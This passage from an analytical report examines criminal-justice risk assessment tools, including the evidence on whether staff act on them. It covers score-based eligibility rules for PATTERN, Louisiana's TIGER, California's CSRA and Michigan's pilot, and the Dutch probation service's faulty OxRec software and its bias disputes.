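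There is better evidence about who drops out. The meta-analyses in Fazel and colleagues' 2024 review link dropping out to low motivation, less education and belonging to an ethnic minority. An agency could misuse this information by giving its places to the people most likely to finish, when those likely to drop out might benefit a great deal if they stayed. Under the specific responsivity principle, the agency should instead adapt the programme, for example with fewer sessions and more help with attendance.

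### Does changing a need reduce reoffending?

The need principle assumes that dynamic factors cause offending, but research on prediction can't establish this. Fazel and colleagues draw a comparison with risk scores for heart disease, which rely heavily on age even though, in their view, age doesn't cause the disease. Similarly, unemployment might predict reoffending partly because heavy drinking leads to both. Finding a heavy drinker a job would then reduce reoffending less than the prediction suggests.

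Measuring a need twice is more informative because it can show whether people who improve reoffend less than people who don't. McGuire and colleagues regard measuring this change as essential to testing the need principle. They mention the STABLE-2007, which assesses changeable factors such as self-control and attitudes in men convicted of sexual offences, as more suitable for this than Static-99R.

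Even if improvement predicts less reoffending, it may not be the cause. Suppose 30% of offenders who stop using drugs reoffend, compared with 50% of those who continue. Some may have stopped because they had just had a child, which could also have kept them away from crime. A reassessment that records the change is still useful for prediction, because someone who has stopped is less likely to reoffend, whatever the reason. But it doesn't show that giving someone else drug treatment would have the same effect.

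To establish whether a need causes reoffending, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a programme that changes the need and then see whether reoffending falls. Such a trial can easily miss a real effect. Suppose that stopping drug use lowers a person's risk of reoffending from 50% to 30%, and that 50 of every 100 people stop without treatment. If a programme raises this to 60, reoffending falls only from 40% to 38%, and a trial would need many thousands of people to detect the difference. If a trial found no effect, the reason might therefore be that the programme changed too few people, not that drug use has no effect on reoffending.

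Reporting changes in needs alongside reoffending can help show why a programme failed to reduce reoffending. If a drug treatment programme didn't reduce drug use, it needs improvement. If drug use fell a great deal but reoffending did not, the agency was probably treating the wrong need.

### Whether plans follow the assessment

An assessment can help only if staff act on it. In *Do Risk Assessment Tools Help Manage and Reduce Risk of Violence* (2018), Viljoen, Cochrane and Jonnson reviewed 73 studies of what happens after staff use a risk tool. The studies covered 31,551 offenders and psychiatric patients.

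Staff seem to use the tools less than they say they do. In one study, 80% of youth probation officers reported using their tool in decisions about services, and 90% in decisions about supervision. When other researchers observed 69 meetings between officers and people on probation, an officer used the tool to manage the case in just one. In a third study, only 8% of plans referred directly to the person's risk assessment.

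Supervision and services tend to be more intensive for people at higher risk. Of 34 studies without a comparison group, 22 found a moderate match between risk and intensity, five found a high match and seven a low one. But staff might have made similar decisions without a tool, since they can often see who has a long record. Two other studies compared decisions made with and without a tool. In one, from 1990, jails that used an early version of the LSI-R moved more of their low-risk prisoners to halfway houses than a jail that did not use it. In the other, youth probation officers gave more weight to risk in decisions about supervision after their agencies adopted a tool, but not in decisions about services.

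Plans match needs less well. Viljoen and colleagues found 17 studies on this. In seven, staff addressed fewer than half of the needs they had identified. In nine, the match was "moderate", generally 50% to 69%. The only study to report a high match relied on officers' descriptions of their own work. None of the 17 had a comparison group without a tool, so they can't show whether tools improved or worsened the match.

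Other needs are included in the plan but never treated. In one study of young people, clinicians' reports commonly mentioned problems with family, school or work, but probation officers provided services for only 31% of the needs. In another, 1% to 5% of young people with high scores for family, education, drug or peer problems received any help with them. Studies differ in what they count as help. One counted a court order to stay off drugs, while another counted only regular attendance at an evidence-based programme.

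When treatment doesn't match a person's assessed needs, the officer is not always to blame. There may be no suitable programme nearby, or the person may not turn up. The officer may also sensibly start with the one or two most urgent problems, which a researcher counting how many needs were addressed would record as a poor match.

Together, these losses can greatly reduce the benefit of assessment. Suppose a programme lowers the risk of people who attend it by ten percentage points, but only 35 of every 100 people who need it attend. Reoffending in the whole group falls by 3.5 points. If 25 of those 35 would have attended without the assessment, only one point of that fall is due to the assessment.

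Viljoen and colleagues found too little evidence to conclude that using risk assessment tools reduces violence or reoffending. Most of the 12 studies they had on this question were in psychiatric settings. In two of the three randomised trials, aggression fell on acute psychiatric wards where nurses used a short checklist. In one of these two trials, nurses also received a list of things to do when a patient scored highly, such as relaxation exercises or one-to-one observation, so the checklist may not account for the whole reduction. The third trial tested a different tool and found no significant effect, although staff assessed only 65% of the patients they were supposed to.

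Violence or reoffending fell in two of the nine non-randomised studies and did not change overall in six, while results were mixed in the other. One of the two favourable studies reported a 15% fall in pretrial crime after courts adopted the PSA, but it did not account for other possible causes, such as a general fall in crime. Viljoen and Vincent (2020) again found that agencies had trouble introducing tools and that staff often failed to follow up the assessments.

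The ward trials are poor evidence for probation. A nurse who sees a high score can act within minutes and will be there for the rest of the shift. A probation officer may see someone for half an hour every fortnight and is trying to prevent an offence that could be a year away.

### What training and guidelines change

Training can improve how staff use assessments. In a 2011 study by Bonta and colleagues, probation officers who took a course called STICS spent more time discussing criminogenic needs, especially attitudes, and showed better skills in helping people change. Their clients were also less likely to reoffend. Bonta is one of the RNR model's creators, so an independent trial would be useful. Two other courses had weaker results. Staff who had eight days of training in risk management got better at matching their plans to needs, but not at matching them to risk. A five-day course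 for nurses did not make their checklist more effective at reducing aggression.

Written guidelines may help too. When researchers added guidelines to the RISC, a Dutch probation tool, officers made more consistent decisions and planned more suitable levels of supervision. But guidelines for another tool, the DASA, did not reduce aggression among patients.

Training staff to score a tool may not be enough to make them use the results. In one large study, youth probation officers completed the standard training for their tool, but young people's risk levels still had no significant association with the officers' decisions. The association appeared only after the agencies adopted policies on how to use the results. Before buying a tool, an agency should therefore decide what staff will do differently for people in each risk band and check that it has the programmes to do it.

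## Laws and policies that tie programmes or release to a score

An agency can tell staff how to use a risk score and still let them depart from it. Some governments have gone further and restricted programmes or release to prisoners whose scores fall in certain risk bands.

An eligibility rule based on a score affects a prisoner very differently from a score that only advises. Dane County judges rejected nearly half of the PSA's recommendations for cash bail, so a defendant with a bad score could still persuade the judge. Under an eligibility rule, there may be nobody with the power to consider a prisoner's case. But the rule can also help prisoners. If the law gives everyone rated low risk an earlier release date, a nervous official can't refuse it.

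The table compares four American systems. California's tool is the California Static Risk Assessment (CSRA).

| | PATTERN (federal prisons) | TIGER (Louisiana) | CSRA (California) | Michigan pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 15 facts, including conduct in prison and courses completed | Mostly the past, such as offences, work history and parole revocations | Age, gender, convictions, breaches of supervision | Not announced |
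| Threshold | Low or minimum risk | Low risk | The top score, 5 | Not announced |
| What depends on it | Using credits towards earlier release | A parole hearing | Community reentry programmes; strictness of parole | Security level |
| Discretion | A warden may grant relief | None over eligibility | Staff can't change an automated score | Not announced |
| Appeal | Internal appeal | None that changes a correct score | To the county that supplied the criminal record | Not announced |

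### PATTERN and earned time credits

The First Step Act of 2018 requires the US Federal Bureau of Prisons to assess prisoners' risk and needs. The Bureau assesses risk with a tool called PATTERN. According to the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, PATTERN has separate scales for men and women, and for general and violent reoffending.

Under the Act, prisoners earn credits for taking part in courses and other approved activities. Those without a disqualifying offence earn ten days of credit for every 30 days of participation, or 15 if they are at minimum or low risk and their risk has not increased over two consecutive assessments (National Institute of Justice, *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool*, 2024). The credits allow them to move earlier to supervised release or to prerelease custody, which means home confinement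 or a residential reentry centre.

The risk rating also determines whether a prisoner can use the credits. In a case before the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, a prisoner named Williams, whom the Bureau had rated high risk, asked for his credits. The government replied that the Bureau applies credits only for people it has rated low or minimum risk over two assessments.

Suppose two men each take part in programmes for 24 periods of 30 days. One qualifies for the higher rate throughout and earns 360 days of credit. The other is high risk and earns 240 days, but he normally can't use any of them unless his score falls.

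This fits awkwardly with the risk principle, since the people who least need a course have the most to gain from attending. A reasonable explanation is that the credits shorten time in prison as well as encouraging treatment, and Congress was more willing to shorten it for low-risk people. High-risk people also have a reason to lower their scores, if they can.

### How far a prisoner can lower the score

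The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Federal Prisons* (2026) counts four static factors in PATTERN and 11 dynamic ones, such as misconduct in prison and completed programmes. Even the items on past violence and escapes depend on how long ago these happened.

The National Institute of Justice calculated scores for 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019, using their first and last assessments in custody.

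| Scale | Average score, first | Average score, last | Low or minimum risk, first | Low or minimum risk, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, general | 43.0 | 36.6 | 41.6% | 52.0% |
| Men, violent | 25.4 | 22.9 | 47.7% | 54.4% |
| Women, general | 26.5 | 20.3 | 75.7% | 81.2% |
| Women, violent | 4.6 | 2.4 | 91.9% | 92.5% |

On the men's general scale, which goes up to 109 points, low risk ends at 39 and high risk begins at 55. A man who starts at the average of 43 would reach low risk with an average fall. A man who starts at 55 has to lose 16 points to get there, two and a half times the average fall. Ageing explains some of the fall, although the Institute found that it did not explain all of it.

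To earn the higher rate of credits, prisoners must be low or minimum risk on both scales for their sex. At most 52% of the men could have met that condition at their last assessment.

A prisoner also needs the opportunity to improve. In the same group, 45% had completed no general programme, and 57% had an identified need for drug treatment but had completed none. Some will have refused and others may not have been able to get a place, but GAO found that the Bureau's records were too inaccurate to determine whether it offered enough programmes. The Bureau was also late with about a quarter of the initial risk assessments for 57,902 people who arrived between June 2022 and March 2024. Such delays matter more for a prisoner who needs two assessments in a row before he can use his credits.

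### Errors in earlier versions

The Bureau was already using PATTERN when official reviewers found mistakes in it. The National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reported discrepancies in how the developers scored, coded and specified some of the items. The published scoring instructions also contained typing errors.

The Bureau corrected the typing errors on its forms but kept the old weights while officials decided how to redo the research. Version 1.3, which the developers rebuilt with corrected data, replaced the faulty version in spring 2022, more than a year after the review. By 5 April 2022, according to the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, the Bureau had used credits to transfer more than 6,100 people to supervised release and 3,155 to prerelease custody. Those transfers presumably relied on scores from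 the earlier version. The score helped to determine when people left prison, so an error in it could do more harm than an error in an advisory score, which a judge can ignore.

On its general scales, the rebuilt version 1.3 of PATTERN still overpredicts reoffending by Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people. A Black man with 40 points is, on average, less likely to be rearrested than a white man with 40 points, yet both fall just outside the low band. COMPAS showed the opposite pattern in Broward County. If police also arrest Black people more readily, PATTERN overstates their actual offending by even more than the arrest figures suggest.

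The attorney general changed the thresholds on the general scales in April 2022, and the Institute credits such changes with reducing the tool's racial impact. A new threshold can make a man eligible even though nothing about him has changed. Officials still exercise discretion under an eligibility rule, but they exercise it for thousands of people at once when they set the threshold. The Bureau has also been working with the University of California, Berkeley, on measuring reconvictions instead of rearrests, which might reduce the overprediction.

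A prisoner who disputes his score can appeal within the Bureau. Conley, a prisoner whose case came before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, had objected that PATTERN counted his offence as violent. The Bureau's national appeals administrator rejected the objection in January 2024 but told him that he could ask his warden for relief despite his high score. In the Maryland case, the government argued that the court had no power to review the Bureau's decision on Williams's credits, and that he had no constitutionally protected interest in them. If courts accept that argument, prisoners with high scores will depend heavily on the warden's discretion.

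### Reoffending among people released

Of the people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019, 46.8% of men and 31.4% of women were rearrested or returned to federal custody within three years. PATTERN's AUCs ranged from 0.745 to 0.776, which is high for a tool that predicts reoffending. Outside consultants did the analysis, but the National Institute of Justice, which hired them, had also developed the tool.

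People who moved to a lower risk category while in prison reoffended least, followed by those who stayed in the same category and then those who moved up. Reassessment is therefore useful for prediction, but this doesn't show that the courses reduced reoffending. A man who has decided to give up crime will probably stay out of fights and sign up for courses, and he might have reoffended less even without the courses.

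The figures also don't measure the effect of the credits. The researchers calculated the scores afterwards from prison records, so these prisoners were not responding to PATTERN. According to GAO, the Justice Department could not yet report recidivism rates under the Act because too little time had passed. The department's duty to report annually expired in 2025, and GAO has asked Congress to consider extending it.

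A low reoffending rate among people released with credits would be little evidence that the credits work, since the law selects these people for being low risk. Suppose 25% of them reoffend, compared with 45% of everyone leaving federal prison. If their scores already predicted a rate of 25%, the credits have made no difference to reoffending.

Researchers could use the threshold for a better test by comparing how often men with 39 points and men with 40 reoffend. The two groups are nearly alike, but normally only the men with 39 points can use their credits. Researchers would have to allow for men who worked hard to get from 40 to 39, because they may be unusually motivated.

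### Parole in Louisiana

Louisiana's tool, TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry), began as a way to allocate help. The state corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University developed it with a $1.75 million federal grant. ProPublica and the newsroom Verite News investigated the tool in 2025. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, told ProPublica that prisons were meant to give the people at highest risk plenty of counselling, therapy and job training.

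Corrections officials began using TIGER risk scores in parole decisions in 2018, as one factor among several. According to an LSU article, Theortric Givens left Angola prison after 44 years partly because TIGER had rated him low risk.

In March 2024, Louisiana Governor Jeff Landry signed a law that made a low-risk score on the TIGER assessment a condition of parole. A separate law abolished parole for nearly everyone who committed a crime after 1 August that year, so the score requirement mainly affects people who were already in prison. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had moderate or high scores, although some were ineligible for parole anyway. Seven experts told ProPublica that no other state used risk scores to exclude so many prisoners automatically.

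Most of TIGER's inputs are static, such as the person's crimes, age at first arrest, work history before prison, marijuana convictions and past parole revocations. Nothing a prisoner does to rehabilitate himself affects the score. Megan Stevenson, who studied risk scores in Virginia and Kentucky, objected that using work history makes poor people less eligible for parole than richer ones. Work history might still be a good predictor, but a 60-year-old man can't change the fact that he had few chances of a job when he was 20.

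The 2024 law also took a threshold meant for allocating courses and used it to refuse hearings. A man wrongly rated as moderate risk may sit through some unnecessary counselling if the rating only decides his courses, but under the law the same error could keep him in prison for years longer. The state should have considered afresh how high a risk justifies refusing a hearing, instead of adopting the existing definition of "moderate".

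### Calvin Alexander and Alonzo Allen

Two months before Calvin Alexander's parole hearing in September 2024, prison officials wrote to say that he was no longer eligible because his TIGER score put him at moderate risk. Alexander was 70 and nearly blind, and used a wheelchair. He was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence on drug charges. His disciplinary record was clean, and he had learned a trade, taken anger management classes and enrolled in drug treatment. Parole violations weigh heavily in the score, and decades earlier he had violated parole on a 1994 drug conviction by drinking and staying out after curfew.

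His health was a good reason to look beyond the score, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. It would have been even more relevant if he were a burglar, since a person in a wheelchair can still sell drugs. A parole board could have considered his health, but the new law gave it no opportunity to do so.

Alonzo Allen had the same TIGER score and a similar criminal history. The board heard his case in 2021, when the score was still advisory. His warden praised his work on his addiction and communication skills, and said he had kept taking classes after they could no longer shorten his sentence. When a board member asked whether the tool might be wrong about him, Allen said it was. The board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later, he was sober and working as a truck driver, and he had not violated his parole.

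One success doesn't show that the board was good at identifying such people, and journalists are more likely to write about a man like Allen than about someone who reoffended. A proper test would compare the reoffending rate of all the moderate-risk people the board released with the rate their scores implied. The two cases do show that the law removed the chance to present recent evidence. Allen was able to present evidence about the previous nine years, while Alexander's score depended on what he had done before those years.

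### Louisiana's defence of the law

The bill's author, State Senator Patrick McMath, said that it would make parole more efficient. He argued that the board could not prioritise the prisoners who most deserved release because too many with no realistic chance were applying. ProPublica replied that the number of cases heard had fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023. This doesn't quite answer him, because the board could be hearing fewer cases and still have a long queue. Even if there was a backlog, the board could have heard low-risk prisoners first and the others later, without excluding anyone.

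The other defence is public safety. Landry called early release an insult to victims and complained of a "revolving door", although the corrections department's own figures showed that recidivism had declined over the previous decade. Sheryl Ranatza, who chaired the parole board from 2012 to the end of 2025 (Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole, *2025 Annual Report*, 2026), also said that the reforms would make the public safer. They may, because people can't commit crimes in the community while they are in prison. But any rule that released fewer people would have the same effect, so this is not a reason to choose this one.

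Paroles fell from an average of 32 a month in 2023 to six a month after the law took effect. TIGER scores account for only part of the fall. Between August and mid-December 2024, the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of the scores, but the law also required a unanimous vote for parole and a longer period without disciplinary offences.

Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued that the rule also appears to violate the US Constitution, which forbids laws that increase a punishment after the crime. She reasoned that the chance of parole has traditionally been part of a sentence and that a prisoner cannot lower his score through good behaviour. The objection would be weaker if he could earn back his eligibility for parole.

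### California's static score

California was slow to disclose its tools. In the California Department of Technology's *AB 302 High-Risk Automated Decision Systems Report* (2026), none of the 197 state agencies that responded reported using a high-risk automated system. The state then disclosed six in June 2026, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). Three belong to the corrections department, including the CSRA, which has existed for years.

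According to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), the CSRA software uses a person's official criminal record to produce a score from 1 to 5, meant to predict a felony arrest within three years of release on parole. A score of 5 means a high risk of violence.

The same score can both help and harm a prisoner. People with moderate or high scores often get priority for places in education and job training, which fits the risk principle. But the state excludes anyone with a score of 5 from its community reentry programmes, which let people serve the end of a sentence outside prison, and puts them under "High Control" supervision on parole. A man could therefore get priority for a welding course but remain excluded from the reentry programme after finishing it, because the course won't change his score.

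The CSRA score also affects later decisions about parole. When a parolee breaks his conditions, a second tool combines his score with the seriousness of the violation to suggest a response. A third uses the score with facts such as his housing and employment to recommend whether to end his parole. These later tools leave staff more room for judgement, but if a conviction in his record is wrong, the mistake can affect him in prison, during supervision and when he asks to be discharged.

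A prisoner whose automated score is based on a mistake in his conviction record has to appeal to the county that reported the conviction, because the corrections department has no power to change the score. He can use the department's own appeal process only if staff calculated the score by hand. In either case, he can dispute the facts but not the rule. If he accepts that every conviction is accurate but argues that they are 30 years old and that he has changed, he has no grounds for appeal.

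California gives staff much more freedom with COMPAS, which its prisons use mainly to assess needs and plan treatment. Staff update the assessment as people complete courses, and a counsellor can override the result if, for example, a very old crime has raised it. The state describes the CSRA as a "second opinion" on COMPAS, but the two tools are only partly independent because both use criminal records.

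### Michigan's prison classification pilot

The Michigan Department of Corrections (MDOC) plans to use a new tool to assign prisoners to security levels. *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC* (Mathews, 2026) reproduces the department's announcement of 29 October 2026. The pilot is due to begin at selected men's prisons on 1 December 2026. Recidiviz, a nonprofit technology organisation that works with agencies in 19 states, helped to develop the tool.

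The department has about 32,000 prisoners and four general security levels, numbered I, II, IV and V. Prisoners at higher levels have less freedom of movement and closer supervision. According to FOX 2 Detroit's *A.I. being used in Michigan prisons to reduce inmate violence*, Level I concentrates on education, skills and preparation for release, while Level V offers mainly violence prevention and therapy. Vocational training and higher education may be easier to get at the lower levels. A wrong classification could therefore affect a prisoner's rehabilitation as well as his daily life.

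Prisons need better classification. According to CBS News (2026), assaults on Michigan prison staff rose from 299 in 2024 to 355 in 2025, and assaults on prisoners rose from 481 to 527. The officers' union has asked for changes in how the corrections department classifies and houses people.

It is unclear whether the new tool's output is binding or advisory. Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, points out that the department has not announced whether staff can override it, what information the tool uses or how it guards against bias. FOX 2 Detroit says the tool uses artificial intelligence, but the department's announcement doesn't call it AI and refers instead to "evidence-based and historical data". Recidiviz advertises AI features on its wider platform, such as automated notes, but these may be unrelated to predicting violence.

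The department expects the tool to predict violence about 30% more accurately, but has not explained how it arrived at that figure. The claim could mean several things:

- The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.78, which would be a remarkable improvement.
- The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.63, so that the part above chance grows by 30%.
- The tool flags 52 of every 100 people who go on to be violent, instead of 40.
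- Of every 100 people it flags, 13 become violent instead of ten.

The last two could also have a drawback, because a tool can catch 30% more violent people by flagging many more prisoners, most of whom will harm nobody. The 30% figure is not evidence of anything yet. The department should publish the counts behind it, including false positives, and say whether it tested the tool on cases the developers had not used to build it.

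The pilot may not settle the question either, because closer supervision at Level V could prevent some assaults and help staff detect others. The department could introduce the tool at randomly chosen prisons first and compare total assaults there with the total at the other prisons. It could also count how many people each system places at the higher levels, since a drop in assaults would be less impressive if it came only from putting more people under tighter restrictions.

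### Consistency and rewards for change

Eligibility rules make parole decisions more consistent. Before 2024, some members of Louisiana's parole board refused everyone with a moderate or high risk score, while others cared more about what a prisoner had achieved, so two men with the same record could get different decisions depending on which members heard the case. Most of the evidence on overrides also gives little reason to assume that officials pick the right exceptions.

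But Louisiana made only refusals consistent, because a moderate score rules out parole while a low score leads only to a hearing, where a single vote can still block release. The First Step Act gives low-risk prisoners more, since their credits are meant to lead to earlier release without a board's approval. They still depend on the Bureau of Prisons to apply those credits. GAO found that it generally applied all the credits people had earned towards supervised release, but not all those towards prerelease custody.

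The biggest drawback of a rule based on static facts is that a prisoner can't improve his position. Alexander told ProPublica that people had lost hope and turned to drugs and violence. This is one man's account, and nobody has measured the effect, but it is plausible that fewer people will behave well or take courses if neither can affect their release. Some will anyway. Allen took classes when he could earn no further reduction, though he could still hope to impress the parole board.

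Counting courses and conduct in the score restores the incentive to take part and behave well, but it can make the score less accurate. PATTERN's developers weighted completed courses using data on people who left prison before completing a course could earn them PATTERN-based credits. Once completion earns credits, people with no interest in changing will also sign up, and completion may become a poorer sign of lower risk. The Bureau would have to keep checking the weights against data on people released more recently. A small loss of accuracy would be worth accepting if more people took treatment that works.

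A fairer rule would use the score to guarantee a benefit to low-risk people and give everyone else an individual hearing instead of a refusal. This fits the evidence on accuracy, which is stronger for identifying people who can safely have less supervision than for identifying those who must stay in prison. Hearings take time, and the board would sometimes release a person who then commits a serious crime, but it would also sometimes release someone like Allen, whom the 2024 law would have kept in prison.

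## Faults in a tool in use: the Dutch probation service's OxRec

An individual hearing can correct a wrong score only if somebody realises the score is wrong. Dutch probation officers could depart from OxRec, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, and they gave their own judgement in every case. But from 2018 OxRec's software used the wrong formula for many of the people they assessed, and nobody found out until an official inspection in 2025.

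The Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) published its findings in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("risky use of algorithms") on 12 February 2026. The report covers the three organisations that make up the probation service. They advise prosecutors, courts and prisons, and used OxRec about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. Their advisory reports gave the OxRec percentage and risk band, so the scores reached judges. Inspectors found 97 published judgments that mention the scores, but Dutch courts publish only some of their judgments.

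### From Swedish prisoners to Dutch suspects

Researchers at the University of Oxford developed OxRec in 2016 from data on 37,100 people released from Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. The Dutch version uses 13 facts: sex, age, length of detention, current and past violent offences, marital status, education, employment, income, neighbourhood, alcohol, drugs and mental disorder. Like OGRS4/G, it calculates a weighted sum, but the weights come from Cox regression, which also accounts for how soon people reoffend. The officer sees the probability of any reoffence and of a violent reoffence, each within one year and within two years. For general reoffending, medium risk begins at 30% and high risk at 50%; for violent reoffending, the thresholds are 10% and 30%.

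Before adopting OxRec, the probation service asked its developers to test it on Dutch records. In *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019) followed 9,072 prisoners and 6,329 people who were not in prison, all assessed in 2011 or 2012. OxRec's original risk estimates were far too high. Within two years, 44% of the Dutch prisoners reoffended, compared with 59% of the Swedish ones, and only 28% of the Dutch non-prisoners did. For each Dutch group, the developers therefore lowered the baseline risk and multiplied all the weights by a common factor, which gave the Dutch version two formulas.

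They did not estimate new weights for the facts, so the relative importance of age, drugs and the other facts still came from Sweden. They aimed to test OxRec rather than create a new tool, and the total number of predicted reoffenders was right after the correction. The inspectorate thinks the weights should have been re-estimated, and there was enough data to do it. About 1,450 of the Dutch prisoners committed a violent reoffence, which is more than 100 for each of the 13 facts. Fazel and colleagues give ten per fact as a minimum for building a tool.

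OxRec also ranked people less well in the Netherlands than in Sweden. Its AUC for violent reoffending fell from 0.75 to 0.68, which is still within the usual range for such tools. *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found an AUC of 0.71 among 1,770 people. OxRec's ability to rank people therefore seems to transfer fairly well between countries, but base rates differ a great deal. In the English study, 43% of people reoffended within two years, while the rate of violent reoffending was 21% in Sweden and 16% among Dutch prisoners. Some of that gap may reflect differences in record-keeping.

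The Dutch definitions also differed from the originals for 11 of the 13 facts. In Sweden a person counted as employed if he had at least four hours of paid work a month, but Dutch officers also counted volunteering and looking after children. A man who volunteered at a food bank would therefore get the weight that Swedish data had linked to a paid job. Fazel and colleagues accept that such differences may have reduced OxRec's accuracy, and advise using more precise definitions in practice.

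The probation service also used OxRec for suspects. The non-prisoners in the Dutch study all had earlier convictions, so a suspect with no convictions might not resemble anyone in either the Swedish or the Dutch data.

### Three faults in the software

By examining the program code, its design documents and the record of past versions, the inspectorate found three faults that had been there since 2018:

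- The software used the prisoner formula for people who had not been detained, and the non-prisoner formula for people who had.
- It treated anyone detained for less than six months as not detained.
- In the general reoffending score, the weight for drug problems was 0.512 instead of 0.571.

The published formulas show how much the swap mattered. If $x$ is the sum of a person's weights, the probability of any reoffence within two years is

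$$p = 1 - S^{\,e^{k(x - 0.039)}}$$

where $S$ is 0.4450 and $k$ is 0.8604 for prisoners, and $S$ is 0.5612 and $k$ is 0.7741 for everyone else. The 0.039 is a fixed adjustment for migration background. For people whose weights add up to zero, the results are as follows.

| | Correct score | Score with the first two faults |
|---|---|---|
| Not detained | 43% (medium) | 54% (high) |
| Detained for less than six months | 54% (high) | 54% (high) |
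| Detained for six months or more | 54% (high) | 43% (medium) |

The swap could also move someone from low to medium risk. For example, a person who had not been detained got 35% when the correct score was 28%.

In the middle row, the two faults cancelled out. The software wrongly classed these people as not detained, but because it had also swapped the two formulas, it gave them the prisoner formula, which was the right one. In the Dutch validation study, 76% of the prisoners had served less than six months, so fixing only the swap would have moved most prisoners from the correct formula to the incorrect one.

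The drug weight did much less harm. For a prisoner with a drug problem whose other weights add up to zero, it lowers the score from about 72% to 70%, which matters only to people near a threshold.

### How many scores were wrong

To estimate the combined effect, the inspectorate compared the software's scores with those the full original model would have produced, using the Dutch recalibration.

| Band given by the software | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
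|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The faults affected the violence score less because its two formulas are more alike. For general reoffending, the average error was about five percentage points when the score was too low and six when it was too high, with some errors above 15 points.

According to an appendix to their report, the inspectors calculated these percentages by generating every possible combination of inputs, more than 2.9 million in all, and counting each one once. A combination that fits thousands of real people therefore counts the same as one that fits nobody. State Secretary Rutte later told parliament that OxRec would have given a different band in about 21% of cases, but that figure is a share of the combinations, not of real cases.

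The difference between simulated and real cases could even have reversed the direction of the error. The report lists four lengths of detention, three of which are six months or more. If the simulation used these categories, most of its simulated people had been detained that long, and those are the people whose scores the swap lowered. But of the 15,401 people in the Dutch validation study, from 2011 and 2012, only 13% had been detained for six months or more, and 41% were not prisoners. If the mix was similar after 2018, the swap raised the scores of about three times as many people as it lowered. ANP's news report *Reclassering pauzeert gebruik algoritme na kritiek Inspectie J&V* said that the system often put the risk too low. That is true of the simulation, but the system may often have put the risk too high for the people officers actually assessed.

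The comparison also counts any departure from a model that includes migration background as an error. The probation service had decided it could not lawfully use that information, so some of the 21% would have remained even if the software had worked perfectly.

### Migration background and severe mental illness

The service left out migration background because using it would have conflicted with the Dutch constitution's ban on discrimination. The formula still needed a value for it, so the developers gave everyone 30.75% of the factor's weight, matching the share of the Swedish prisoners who had a migration background.

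The weight is negative, which means that Swedish prisoners with a migration background reoffended slightly less than others with the same recorded facts. A Dutch prisoner with a migration background whose other weights add up to zero scores 54.3%, but would score 51.6% if the formula took his background into account. An otherwise identical prisoner without a migration background also scores 54.3%, instead of 55.5%. Ignoring migration background was meant to prevent discrimination, but it raises the scores of prisoners who have one, in this example by almost three points. This comparison assumes that the Swedish pattern holds in the Netherlands, which the validation study could not test because it had no data on migration background.

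OxRec also assumed that nobody had a severe mental illness such as psychosis. The Dutch records did not include this, and Fazel and colleagues set it to zero for everyone on the grounds that it was rare (3% in the Swedish data). Officers had no way to enter it, so the violence score was too low for anyone with such an illness. The general score was probably unaffected, because the developers list the item as missing only from the violence formulas.

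The inspectorate regards fixed values as normal when researchers calculate the risk of a whole group, but not when an officer assesses one person. This seems right, because recalibrating the baseline corrects the average but still leaves the risk of a man with psychosis understated. Re-estimating the weights without the two missing facts would have been better, though no formula can allow for an illness that nobody records. An officer who knew about the gap could have allowed for the illness in her own verdict, but the service did not explain OxRec well enough for staff to recognise when it was less reliable.

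### The dispute over neighbourhood and income

In 2020 Gijs van Dijck, a Dutch law professor, argued that OxRec's neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, because people with a migration background are concentrated in certain areas. The probation service replied that OxRec had no question about ethnicity. The responsible minister said that the neighbourhood score selected people by socio-economic status, not by ethnicity. Neither reply addressed his objection that neighbourhood acts as a proxy for ethnicity.

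The Netherlands' human rights institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, classes neighbourhood and income as likely proxies for race or nationality. It accepts them in risk profiling only if the agency shows that they substantially improve the tool, that no reasonable alternative exists and that the benefits outweigh the harm, and if it keeps monitoring the results. The inspectorate found that the probation service had met none of the conditions it checked, and concluded that the current use of OxRec was prohibited.

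The service had defended the neighbourhood score by saying it had "minimal impact", changing results by 0 to 2% on average. If so, the score probably did little harm, but the service had little reason to keep it. Nobody has measured the effect of removing income.

In March 2026 the government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that OxRec makes no direct distinction by race or ethnicity, and that using neighbourhood and income can be justified under strict conditions. Whether OxRec disadvantaged people with a migration background is still unknown. Jessica Westerik of Reclassering Nederland, speaking for all three organisations, told the broadcaster NOS that the service does not record nationality or ethnicity, according to a copy of the NOS report in Waarmaarraar's *Kans op herhaling criminelen jarenlang verkeerd berekend door reclassering*. This protects people from direct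 discrimination, but it also means the service can't check for indirect discrimination without linking its scores to another source.

### Why human review did not catch the faults

Officers first collected information on nine areas of a person's life, such as housing, work and attitudes, using a structured questionnaire called the RISC. They then filled in OxRec. The software showed them the result, copied it into the report and immediately prompted them to enter their own judgement. In 2023 and 2024, that judgement matched OxRec's risk band in 78% of cases.

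Some of those officers would have chosen the same band anyway. But a 2021 study by the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, which the inspectorate cites, found that the OxRec score and criminal history had the most influence on the officer's general verdict, and that OxRec had the most influence on the verdict about violence. Inspectors also interviewed five officers, too few to show how common their views were. Some said that OxRec counted as much as their own estimate, saved them some thinking and could settle a doubtful case. Others said that they still had to justify their verdict in full and could depart from the tool.

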